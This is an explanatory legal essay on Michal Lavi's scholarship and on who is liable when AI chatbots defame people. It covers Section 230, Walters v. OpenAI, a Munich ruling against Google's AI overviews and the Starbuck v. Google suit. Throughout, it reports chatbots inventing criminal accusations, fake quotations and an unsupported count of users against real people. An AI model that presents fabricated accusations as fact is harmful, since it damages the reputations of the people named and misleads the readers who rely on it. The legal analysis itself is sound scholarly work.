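# Michal Lavi on who is liable when AI systems defame people

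## Michal Lavi's work and the law of defamation

Michal Lavi is an Israeli legal scholar who studies when online services should be held responsible for harmful things people write on them. Much of her work concerns defamation, the publication of false statements that damage someone's reputation. Generative AI has added a new kind of defamation case. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies using a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which. They sometimes present invented claims as fact, and these are known as hallucinations. If a chatbot falsely says that a real person committed a crime, that person may lose a job or a loan. Since no human wrote the statement, such cases raise the question of who is liable for it.

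Courts have only begun to consider who is liable when AI systems defame people. In the best-known American decision, Walters v. OpenAI, the claimant lost on grounds that Tedone (2026) describes as relatively conventional in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. No article by Lavi appears to take chatbot defamation as its main subject. Lavi has written many works on related problems, some of them very close to this one, but judging how far their arguments apply to chatbots takes some care.

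### Lavi's career and writings

Lavi earned a doctorate at the University of Haifa under Tal Zarsky. According to the Hebrew University, the dissertation was on the vicarious, contributory and direct liability of online intermediaries for speech torts. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and an intermediary is a service that carries or organises what others say, such as a social network or a search engine. Direct liability falls on whoever commits the wrong, vicarious liability on someone who had control over the wrongdoer, and contributory liability on someone who helped. Lavi published a Hebrew book on the same subject in 2018. The author's note to Lavi's *Eternal Accountability?* (2025) lists that book and Lavi's post as senior research fellow at the Hadar Jabotinsky Center, which does interdisciplinary research on financial markets, crises and technology.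 The center's founder, Hadar Jabotinsky, has co-written several of Lavi's recent articles.

Lavi's early work is about platforms. In *Taking Out of Context*, Lavi (2017) proposed tying an intermediary's liability to how it treats context, distinguishing services that spread a user's statement in keeping with its original setting from those that lift it out of that setting. Lavi also distinguished between full dissemination, selective dissemination and adoption of a defamatory statement. On this view, an intermediary's liability depends on what it did with the statement, not just on whether it carried it.

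Over the next few years Lavi turned to the way falsehoods spread. In *Publish, Share, Re-Tweet, and Repeat*, Lavi (2021) argued for tools that remove a defamatory statement from every profile and location it has reached, and for incentives that would lead platforms to adopt them. In one of two Hebrew articles from 2020, Lavi proposed that intermediaries should have to build such tools to qualify for safe harbour (an exemption from liability if they follow set rules). In the other, Lavi proposed reducing the liability of people who merely pressed a share button, provided the victim can trace the original publisher. Lavi returns to both proposals in *Eternal Accountability?*.

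In *Manipulating, Lying, and Engineering the Future*, Lavi (2023) turned to influence over consumers. Companies record how people behave, analyse the records and use them to aim messages at individuals, a business model that Lavi calls surveillance capitalism. Lavi accepts that sellers have always tried to sway buyers, but argues that AI, big data and the Internet of Things (everyday objects that collect and send data) change the scale, scope and depth of the influence, so that companies treat people as instruments and steer them into choices that may harm their own welfare. Lavi rejects an outright ban on manipulation because it takes many forms and a ban could undermine free markets and even free speech. The proposal instead targets lies and misrepresentations by "powerful commercial speakers", who would have to disclose contextual elements of their advertisements and avoid false information.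 Besides enforcement by public authorities, Lavi wants a new remedy that would compensate people for the infringement of their autonomy when a powerful speaker lies about a product or fails to make a required disclosure about it. Lavi would also limit how long companies may keep data for commercial purposes to address the longer-term effects, since old data can tie people to their past decisions. Lavi answers the objection that these measures conflict with the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, by arguing that they promote freedom of expression.

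Manipulation wrongs the person influenced, whereas defamation wrongs the person spoken about. If a bank's AI assistant falsely tells a loan officer that an applicant has a conviction for fraud, the officer is misinformed, but the applicant's reputation suffers. Compensation for infringed autonomy would go to the officer instead of the applicant. A company can also manipulate a customer with statements that are all true, and a chatbot can defame someone although nobody meant to influence anyone, as with the invented conviction, which doesn't help sell anything. One could borrow the 2023 article's idea that powerful companies owe a duty not to spread falsehoods, but Lavi built that duty around commerce with consumers, and extending it to false statements about third parties is an inference.

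Lavi first wrote about generative AI in 2024, in an article with Jabotinsky on whether a chatbot can count as a co-author. The article dealt with credit and copyright and proposed a duty to disclose that AI assisted in the writing. *Targeting Children* (Lavi, 2024) was still about platforms, and proposed a duty of care for algorithms that recommend content to children. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Jabotinsky and Lavi (2025) accepted AI as an aid to lawyers and judges but rejected outright its use to replace them in court. In 2026 the two wrote about deepfakes (hyper-realistic fake audio and video) in financial markets.

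The co-authorship article, *AI in the Courtroom* and the deepfake article all discuss generative AI. So does *Eternal Accountability?*, which is about a defamatory film. Lavi also considers there AI systems that publish and spread defamation on their own, which makes it the closest of the writings to the chatbot problem. The 2017 and 2021 articles, the 2018 book and *Targeting Children* concern platforms. The 2023 article discusses AI as a means of profiling and persuading consumers, but does not address false statements about other people.

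### What a claimant must prove in the United States

American defamation law is mostly state law, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes the core of a defamation claim as a damaging false statement of fact, made to a third party with some degree of fault.

The statement must be about the claimant and must be something a reasonable reader would take as fact, which excludes most opinions and obvious jokes. In defamation law, publication only requires communicating the statement to one person other than its subject. If a chatbot invents a crime, the claim is not published when the accused person asks about himself and reads the answer alone, but it is published when his employer asks and reads it. Written defamation is libel, so a chatbot's text would normally be treated as libel.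 A person who repeats someone else's defamatory statement can also be liable, under the rule on republication.

The level of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove actual malice, and it later extended the rule to public figures, such as celebrities and people who have thrust themselves into a public controversy. Actual malice, which does not require spite, means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness requires that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Court let states set the standard for private individuals, so long as they do not impose liability without fault. Most states chose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The same AI hallucination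 could therefore support a claim by a private individual but not by a public official.

In *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Tenzer argues that AI, unlike earlier technologies, does little to disrupt proof of the tort, although claimants still face hurdles on its elements. This seems right for publication and falsity, but less so for fault. Negligence and actual malice are standards for people, and a language model does not take care or have doubts, so a claimant has to show carelessness or knowledge on the part of a person or company behind the output.

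### Developers, deployers and users

Usually, more than one party could be liable. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to the public in a product. One company can be both, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. If the bank in the earlier example licensed its assistant's model from another company, it is only a deployer. The user types the prompt and may then pass the output on. The loan officer is a user who could be liable for republishing the false reply by forwarding it to a colleague.

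The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) reported that, according to legal experts, developers, platforms and users could all face liability, depending on human involvement. When a user posts a chatbot's statement on a social network, the network is an ordinary intermediary carrying someone else's content. Lavi's older arguments apply directly to the network, but applying them to the company that generated the statement requires a further step.

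### The wording of Section 230

In the United States, most online services sued for defamation rely first on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under its central provision, subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat anyone who runs or uses an online service (an "interactive computer service", in the statute's terms) as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from someone else. If a person writes on a social network that a neighbour is a thief, the neighbour can sue the writer but not the network.

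The statute gives a service immunity only for information provided by "another" information content provider, which it defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A service that helps to create a statement is therefore a content provider itself and has no immunity for that statement. In a 2020 opinion that Mass Law Blog quotes, Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas stressed that the definition is not confined to the primary author.

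The provision covers users as well as providers. The California Supreme Court relied on the word "user" in Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006) to protect a woman who had reposted another person's article online. Since Zeran v. America Online, a 1997 federal appeals decision, courts have also held that a service keeps its immunity even if it leaves a defamatory post up after the victim reports it.

### How Israeli law differs

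Israeli law takes nearly the opposite approach on this last point. Israel has no counterpart to Section 230, and its courts apply a notice and takedown rule to unlawful content. Under this rule, an intermediary need not search for defamation, but it may be liable if it ignores the victim's complaint and a court later finds the content defamatory. Lavi explains that many courts follow the rule even though it comes from an electronic commerce bill that the Israeli parliament never passed.

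Israel's main defamation statute is the Defamation (Prohibition) Law of 1965. Its definition of defamation covers statements that may humiliate a person or make that person a target of hatred, whether or not they are false. Truth is a defence only if the publication also served the public interest. Israeli law has no actual malice rule for public figures. Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty does not expressly mention freedom of expression, so judges have derived it from the right to dignity, and they balance it against the right to a good name.

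American and Israeli law also treat repetition differently. American courts follow the single-publication rule, under which an edition of a book or a posting on a website gives rise to one claim, and the time limit for suing runs from its first release. In Israel, each copy or transmission can give rise to a separate claim with its own seven-year limitation period. England abandoned a similar rule in 2013. In a 2022 case about the film *Jenin, Jenin*, a majority of the Israeli Supreme Court went further and treated the wrong as continuing for as long as copies remained accessible to the public. If a chatbot told a hundred users about the same invented conviction, the Israeli rule would seem to allow a hundred claims, though that too is an inference from a case about a film.

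An Israeli user who shares a defamatory post is also more exposed to liability than an American one, because Israel's Supreme Court held in Shaul v. Nidaily Communications (2020) that sharing such a post is itself a publication. Under the 1965 law, though, a court setting damages may count it in the defendant's favor that they only repeated what someone else had said and named the source.

Often the victim cannot identify the author. In Mor, in 2010, the Supreme Court declined to order the unmasking of an anonymous internet user, holding that civil law had no suitable procedure for it. Several bills to create one have since failed in parliament, although some lower courts have begun to weaken the ruling. Such a victim has only the intermediary to turn to, which may be one reason so much of Lavi's work starts with intermediaries.

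## Whether Section 230 protects AI companies

To claim immunity under Section 230 for something its chatbot wrote about a person, an AI company must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the statement, and that someone else provided the information. If it can't show all three, it has no immunity, but the claimant must still prove defamation. The court in Walters v. OpenAI ruled for OpenAI on other grounds and did not decide whether Section 230 applied.

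A chatbot company should easily meet the first requirement. In Batzel v. Smith (2003), a federal appeals court held that even a man who ran a website and email newsletter about stolen art met it.

A defamation claim also meets the second requirement almost by definition, since publication is one of its elements. Claimants in other kinds of cases have avoided Section 230 because their claims did not meet this requirement. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photograph, after three boys died in a car that had reached 123 miles per hour. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the suit proceed because the claim was about the filter's design and did not depend on what any message said. Someone falsely accused by a chatbot could also argue that the program was badly designed, but that claim would still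 depend on what the program wrote, so Lemmon probably doesn't help much.

The remaining question is who provided the information. When a person posts on a social network, that person is the source. A chatbot's reply has several possible sources: the people whose writing the developer used for training, the user who typed the prompt, and the company whose program put the words together. Under the statute, anyone responsible for content even "in part" counts as a source, so the company loses its immunity if it is partly responsible for the reply.

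### What counts as developing content

Courts mostly decide this with a test from Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). The website matched people looking for shared housing. It made them state their gender, sexual orientation and parental status, and their preferences for each, partly through drop-down menus. A fair housing group sued for discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held that a site helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done that by writing the menus and requiring an answer, so it lost immunity for the menus and for the searches and emails that relied on them. It kept immunity for what users wrote in an open text box. The court added that a site does not become a developer by offering "neutral tools" that some people use unlawfully.

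Later courts put recommendation algorithms in the neutral category. In Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019), a website emailed a man when a dealer answered his post in a group about buying heroin, and he died from what he bought. The Ninth Circuit found the site immune because its recommendations and notifications were not content in themselves. Facebook won on similar grounds in Force v. Facebook (2019), a suit by families of victims of Hamas attacks. Chief Judge Katzmann dissented in part, reasoning that the families were complaining about connections Facebook's algorithms had made between people, not about anything those people had written.

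Lavi (2021), in *Targeting Exceptions*, found these decisions contradictory and the standard for losing immunity unclear. Lavi criticizes the courts more sharply in *Targeting Children*, arguing that those that read Section 230 broadly never consider whether the company was careless and overlook how recommending content changes its effect. A video that a company keeps showing viewers unasked, because of what it knows about them, affects them differently from a video they searched for.

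Lavi also criticizes the reasoning in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter and other companies had aided a terrorist attack. The Court called the companies' algorithms "agnostic" about content and said that, once the algorithms were running, the companies had at most stood back and watched. Lavi objects that the Court left out the earlier stage, when people designed and programmed the algorithms. The Court decided the case under an anti-terrorism statute and did not address Section 230.

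Some decisions support Lavi's position. In Vargas v. Facebook (2023), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity over housing advertisements, partly because Facebook had used its own data to work out which protected groups its users belonged to. In Anderson v. TikTok, a mother sued after her daughter died attempting a choking challenge that TikTok had recommended. A trial court dismissed the case in 2022, which Lavi cites as an example of a court reading the immunity broadly. In August 2024, after Lavi had written, a federal appeals court revived the case and held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression.

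### Where Lavi draws the line

In *Targeting Exceptions*, a paper about fake news, Lavi ties a platform's liability to the part it plays in spreading a story. Lavi would keep platforms immune for hosting posts and providing buttons to share them. Moderation would also stay immune, even when a platform leaves up a defamatory story after a complaint, because platforms facing liability would delete satire and lawful criticism to be safe.

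For recommendations, Lavi would make Section 230 protection depend on the algorithm. A company would be protected if its algorithm is "policy neutral", meaning that it ranks content by each user's tastes and activity. It would be liable if the algorithm is "policy directed", meaning that the company has set it to favour certain content, for instance by placing fake stories above true ones. Lavi concedes that no algorithm is entirely neutral, since the company always sets its parameters, and that outsiders may struggle to tell the two types apart because companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets. Lavi also says that companies "cannot have it both ways", claiming to be speakers when they want First Amendment protection and mere tools when someone sues them. The appeals court in Anderson later reasoned similarly.

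In *Targeting Children*, Lavi goes further and argues that a company that targets children with recommendations should be liable for negligent design even if the content is lawful. The company would have a duty not to send algorithmic recommendations to anyone who is under eighteen or has not verified their age, and adults would have to opt in. Because the duty covers all recommendations, nobody has to define harmful content, which Lavi expects to help the rule survive a constitutional challenge. Families could sue if a child acted on harmful recommendations and was severely injured or died.

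### How Lavi answers the objections

Lavi argues that a company can be responsible for a learning algorithm even if it did not predict the algorithm's behaviour, because people choose the system's purpose, train it and decide whether to switch it on. They can also restrict what it learns or block particular results. Lavi cites ChatGPT, which OpenAI had set to decline certain subjects, as one example. Courts would have to decide how much programming, auditing and monitoring is reasonable by weighing costs against benefits.

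Causation is harder to prove. Many children saw the choking challenge and did not try it, and a child who was harmed might have been harmed anyway. Lavi points out that platforms' data can show whether a child reached a video through a recommendation or independently. Where doubt remains, Lavi would reduce the damages instead of dismissing the claim. If there was a 30% chance that a company's recommendations caused a child's eating disorder, the company would pay 30% of the loss. Lavi takes this approach from the loss of chance doctrine, which courts have applied mainly in medical malpractice and mass tort cases. It applies only when the harm has already happened.

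Lavi argues that the First Amendment does not protect targeting because it is business conduct, not speech: an algorithm calculates correlations and does not know what it is recommending. Even if targeting is speech, Lavi argues, it deserves less protection than human speech, and the government may restrict it as commercial speech to protect children, who could still search for the content. The claim that targeting is not speech looks weaker since Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices in compiling a feed as protected expression, although it left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

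### From recommended content to composed text

Lavi's reasoning here is about content that other people made, so applying it to text a model composes is an inference. A claimant could more easily show that the company was a source of the information in a chatbot case than in Lavi's own cases. Lavi has to show that a platform contributes to someone else's video by choosing who sees it. When a chatbot invents an accusation, the company's program produces it, with no earlier video or post from someone else.

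Lavi distinguishes neutral algorithms from directed ones, and wanted to spare neutral recommendations because liability would lead platforms to hold back other people's legitimate content. A model that invents a conviction seems neutral in this sense, since the company usually has no agenda, but blocking the invented accusation doesn't hold back anyone else's content. Some of the worry remains, because a cautious company might stop its chatbot from answering any question about a named person, and users would lose true answers along with false ones.

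The duty of care applies less well to AI defamation. Lavi designed it to protect children who receive content, and turning off recommendations for under-eighteens would not help a dentist whom a chatbot defames when adults ask about him. The reply about unpredictable algorithms does apply, and ChatGPT was already one of its examples. Company records could also show what a chatbot told each user, though the claimant might still have to prove that a reader believed it and acted on it.

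The argument that algorithmic output isn't speech creates a problem for defamation claimants. Lavi supports it by quoting the law professor Dan Burk, who holds that text from a language model has no speaker and so no communicative meaning. If Burk is right, it is hard to see how the text can defame anyone. Claimants don't need the argument anyway, since the First Amendment already allows some defamation suits.

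### Whether the program creates the statement

In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post from the draft of a longer article called *Large Libel Models?*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a suit against an AI company treats it as the publisher of information the company itself provided. Congress chose to protect companies that carry other people's messages, but not companies that create messages no one else had expressed. Volokh also relies on the Roommates.com test, reasoning that a program that makes an accusation out of text containing none has surely contributed to what makes the accusation unlawful.

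Volokh rejects the argument that AI companies should be immune because a model picks each word using patterns in other people's writing, since everyone writes with words they got from others. A blogger who reposts a defamatory article is immune under cases such as Barrett v. Rosenthal, but a blogger who assembled a new accusation by taking each word from a different web page would not be. Volokh also gives two policy reasons against immunity. The first is that readers will judge an AI program's statement by the program's credibility, whereas they recognise a blog post found through Google as the blogger's. The second is that immunity for AI output would leave the victim with no one to sue, while in an ordinary Section 230 case the victim can at least in theory sue the author.

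Derek Bambauer and Mihai Surdeanu disagree, arguing in *Authorbots* (2023) that Section 230 is likely to protect the creators of systems like ChatGPT in many cases. Much of what such a system produces does come from its training data and the user's query. But the Volokh Conspiracy post cites Bambauer for the idea that a program may keep its immunity when it accurately restates or summarises existing material, and says its own argument is about programs that produce new meaning. The two sides seem to disagree mainly over how much of a chatbot's output is new.

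Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that immunity depends on a system's technical design. A chatbot that searches the web and displays passages word for word works much like a search engine, while one that answers from patterns it learned in training has no specific passage to quote. Many products now do both in a single reply. The three also urge policymakers to consider which designs the law will encourage. If quoting brings immunity and paraphrasing doesn't, companies have a reason to make their chatbots quote more.

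### Three answers about one dentist

Suppose that someone looking for a dentist asks a chatbot about Nora Feld, who is invented for this example.

In one version, the chatbot links to a former patient's blog and quotes word for word its false claim that Feld was drunk while pulling a tooth. The blogger provided the information, so the company is probably immune. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google when it displayed snippets of web pages in its search results, and The Volokh Conspiracy post distinguishes such snippets from text that a program composes. Bambauer and Surdeanu would presumably agree. Lavi would too, based on the 2021 distinction, unless the company had set its chatbot to favour scandal. Lavi's older work on context suggests a problem if the blog was plainly satire and the chatbot left that out, because readers would take the accurate quotation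 for a real accusation.

In another version, the chatbot summarises a newspaper report that truthfully says Feld testified against a business partner whom a court then convicted of insurance fraud. The summary says the court convicted Feld. The newspaper supplied the people and events, but only the false accusation is unlawful, and it first appeared in the summary. On Volokh's reasoning, the company has no immunity, and the distinction between restating and producing new meaning leads to the same result.

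The company's best precedent would again be O'Kroley. Google's snippet had run together two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases, so that Colin O'Kroley seemed to be involved in one about indecency with a child. Google was immune even though its own trimming created that impression. But all the words in the snippet came from the page, whereas the newspaper never wrote that a court had convicted Feld. The company should probably lose, but a court could more easily rule for it in this version than if the accusation had no source. If the user had asked what sentence Feld received for her fraud, the company could also argue that the user had supplied the accusation.

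Finally, suppose the chatbot writes that Feld lost her licence for assaulting a patient, and no source says so. The argument for immunity is weakest here, because the company would have to claim that the people who wrote its training data jointly provided the statement, although none of them accused Feld of anything. Volokh's example of the blogger who copies single words fits this case exactly.

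Feld may not know whether the chatbot garbled a source or had none. A chatbot can attach a real link to a claim that the linked page doesn't make, and perhaps only the company's records will show which happened.

Congress could remove the uncertainty. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a 2023 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have excluded claims over generative AI from the immunity. Lavi thought it could encourage companies to invest heavily in preventing harm. The bill would have covered all three answers about Feld, so a chatbot company could have been liable for quoting the patient's blog, while a search engine that displayed the same sentence as a snippet would have stayed immune. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

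## What fault and what harm must be shown

An AI company without Section 230 immunity is liable only if the claimant proves that the output stated a fact, that the company published it, that someone was at fault and, in many cases, that the claimant's reputation suffered. Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023) analyzed these elements two years before the Georgia court decided Walters v. OpenAI, and the judge disagreed with part of the analysis.

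### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, was looking into a lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought the suit. Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents, according to AEI, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Riehl tried the same link twice more, and ChatGPT then produced a summary saying that the complaint accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint made no such accusation. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the foundation sued.

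Riehl sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its media spokespeople, so Riehl had good reason to doubt the summary. He never published it, and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

Walters sued anyway. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output is not publication. The court refused without explanation, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes. After the parties exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on May 19, 2025. She found that the output did not state a fact, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters could recover no damages. Any one of these grounds would have been enough for OpenAI to win.

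### Whether a chatbot's answer states a fact

Cason judged the summary by how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood it. That reader knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", had seen repeated warnings about errors, and would have checked the accusation before believing it. Because Riehl did not believe the accusation, Cason held that the summary had no defamatory meaning. Goldman, a law professor, points out that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability.

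Volokh argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that disclaimers do not defeat liability. Users who accept a disclaimer may waive their own rights, but they can't waive the rights of the person the chatbot accuses. An accusation is also still a statement of fact when it comes with a warning. A newspaper that calls John Smith a child molester is liable even if it adds that this might be inaccurate. Someone who passes on a rumour is liable even if they call it a rumour and, under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, even if they say they don't believe it. Labelling a text as fiction or parody can prevent liability, because then nobody is asserting a fact. But AI companies advertise their chatbots as reliable, while admitting some risk of error, and don't sell them as fiction writers.

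Volokh and the court disagree less about Riehl than about other users. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh describes asking ChatGPT for law professors with criminal convictions. It named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim and apologised when he asked for details. Volokh accepts that a user who saw both answers would not have received a defamatory message. Riehl was in a similar position, because he had just read that ChatGPT couldn't open the complaint. Most people ask once and don't read the disclaimers. If Cason's reasoning also applies to them, it is hard to reconcile with the rule for newspapers.

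A year later, on May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I rejected a similar argument and ruled for two related publishers against Google (LG München I (2026)). When someone typed the name of their online shop into the search box, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI overview, a summary that Google generates for some searches, then presented the shop as known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers at all.

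Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a false statement is still unlawful even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable whatever the article says, and found that nothing in the overview warned readers it might be unreliable. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. A prominent warning inside the overview might therefore have helped Google, though probably not much.

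The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order was an interim injunction, for which German law requires no fault. The publishers did not seek damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor (2026) in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The ruling was not yet final in mid-June.

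### Publication to one reader

Volokh writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* that defamation law has always covered personal letters, telephone calls and notes in an ex-employee's file. He is answering those who argue that a chatbot publishes nothing because it answers one person at a time and words each answer differently. Wide publicity matters for some other torts, such as false light, which concerns misleading portrayals of a person. Judge Cason did not base her judgment in *Walters* on publication, so the case does not contradict Volokh's position.

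Proving publication is harder, since chats are private and the victim may not know who saw what. In October 2025 Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI products had generated about him since August. They included claims that he had been convicted of assault, had shot a man in the leg and had been accused of raping a minor. Google does not contend that any of these claims are true, but it argued that Starbuck had failed to say who received the statements. Starbuck replied that two people had asked him about such claims, and that Google's own AI had generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the AI's output as evidence while claiming that the AI habitually produced falsehoods.

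On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams (2026) reasoned that the count of 2.8 million was at least possibly right, which is all that Delaware requires at this stage. Google had also relied on its disclaimers and on *Walters*. Adams answered that Cason had decided that case on evidence, while the Delaware court did not yet know what warnings Google's users had seen. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement. The case now moves to the exchange of evidence, which may discredit the count. Google's logs will be much better evidence than the chatbot's number, because a chatbot normally has no access to the records needed for such a count and may have invented it.

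### Actual malice after a complaint

Cason found that Walters was a public figure and so had to prove actual malice. She found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known what ChatGPT would tell Riehl. She also relied on the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Goldman reads the opinion as implying that such efforts always rule out actual malice.

Volokh agrees that a company will rarely know in advance that its program will defame a particular person, but argues that this changes once the person complains. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* uses the example of R.R., about whom a program invented a federal prosecution and press quotations about it. R.R. tells the company that the quotations don't exist and that there is no record of a prosecution, which an employee can confirm with a quick search.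 Without retraining the model, the company can then add the false assertion to a table and use a separate filter to check each draft answer against the table and remove the assertion before the user sees it. If the company does nothing and the program keeps repeating the accusation, the company is now acting with knowledge that the accusation is false or reckless disregard of whether it is, and even a public official could sue.

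Volokh's main support for this procedure, notice and blocking, comes from newspaper law. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper could be liable for purposely avoiding the truth when the claimant had made tapes available and nobody at the paper listened to them. On this view, OpenAI's general efforts would not excuse it for ignoring a specific complaint. Walters never asked for a correction, so Cason did not have to decide the point.

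The filter would miss some versions of an accusation, because a model can word it in many ways, and it would block some harmless mentions of the person. Volokh asks only for reasonable steps, and a company that claims even these are impractical would have to prove it. People who deliberately evade the filter would probably know not to trust the result. The company also wouldn't have to investigate when its program accurately reports a credible source's allegation and the subject simply disputes it.

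Lavi worries in *Targeting Exceptions* that platforms will delete lawful posts after complaints. AI companies may do something similar, such as blocking a true but embarrassing answer because a politician complained. Volokh's exception for disputed allegations helps, but someone at the company still has to decide whether an allegation is disputed or the AI made it up.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes a complaint that would be harder to handle than R.R.'s. The SEC, the American securities regulator, accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court ruled against him on registration but not on fraud, and he then settled without admitting the allegations. He has sued Google and X, alleging that their AI products showed users statements that a court had found fraud, and continued to do so after he informed the companies.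 Volokh counts these as the eighth and ninth American lawsuits over AI libel. A filter that removed every sentence connecting Grybniak with fraud would also remove the true statement that the SEC accused him of it.

In December 2023 Starbuck wrote publicly to Google on X that Bard, its chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee took up the complaint but told him two months later that she could not help and had resigned. Starbuck then sent Google's legal department written notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements in the lawsuit came after them. Adams, who had not seen the notices, accepted that this could support a finding of actual malice.

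Starbuck will eventually have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible for the output acted with actual malice. Lawyers may have received the complaint while engineers controlled the program, and Adams left open whose knowledge counts. If only the engineers' knowledge counts, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints away from them, which would defeat the purpose of notice and blocking.

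The Munich publishers also had trouble reaching the right people. When they emailed a complaint, Google replied that it could not process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form. Three weeks after the first complaint, it asked for more information. LG München I considered that Google's duty to check might begin only with notice, but found that Google had received notice and still had not compared the overview with its sources. By the time of the judgment, new overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company, so a targeted correction seems to have been possible.

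### Negligence before any complaint

In most states a private individual only has to prove negligence. Cason held that Walters would have lost on this standard too, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert called its precautions industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability. Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry standards, because OpenAI largely sets them and will nearly always meet them.

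Volokh borrows from the law on badly designed products and asks whether the company left out a reasonable precaution. Releasing a fallible chatbot is not enough by itself to show fault. The company could have the program check that any quotation it attributes to a source exists. If that proves impractical, the program could stop using quotation marks, which readers take to mean that the words are real. It could also recheck a draft that seems to accuse someone of misconduct, since ChatGPT withdrew the plagiarism claim as soon as Volokh asked about it. Volokh also looks at whether the company considered the risk at all. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech and advice on self-harm but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation.

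Walters offered no evidence of this kind, so Cason's ruling on negligence does not contradict Volokh. The proposals date from 2023, and checking should be easier for products that consult web pages while they answer. The Munich court thought Google could at least compare an overview with the pages it was based on.

The Volokh Conspiracy also sets out a constitutional objection. The Supreme Court allowed negligence claims with individual news stories in mind, and a reporter can reduce the risk by checking a story with extra care. An AI company may be unable to check each answer that way. Volokh also concedes that juries would have to judge complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible.

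A law clinic at New York University filed a brief in Walters seeking a middle position, as the NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* explains. The clinic objected that a standard focused on "real-time" monitoring would leave people without a remedy even when a company knew its program kept repeating the same false accusation. It also thought Walters's own theory would make it practically impossible to offer generative AI.

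Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, are more protective of AI companies. They argue that hallucinations are inevitable and sometimes even desirable, and that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them, as it does for some human errors. In return, companies would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and keep search records for a limited time, so that victims could prove harm to their reputations. A company that did both would count as a distributor, like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the material it distributes is defamatory. Users who carelessly spread a hallucination would be like an incompetent or unscrupulous journalist who relies on a bad source.

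Once someone has complained, this might not differ much from notice and blocking, which Volokh also defends by comparison with bookshops. Before any complaint, Lidsky and Daves would presumably protect a company that had given warnings, even if it had skipped an easy check on quotations. Volokh would hold AI companies to a stricter standard than bookshops because they create the programs and can reduce the errors. His view seems better where the check is easy, since a company can test its own program but a bookseller cannot read every book.

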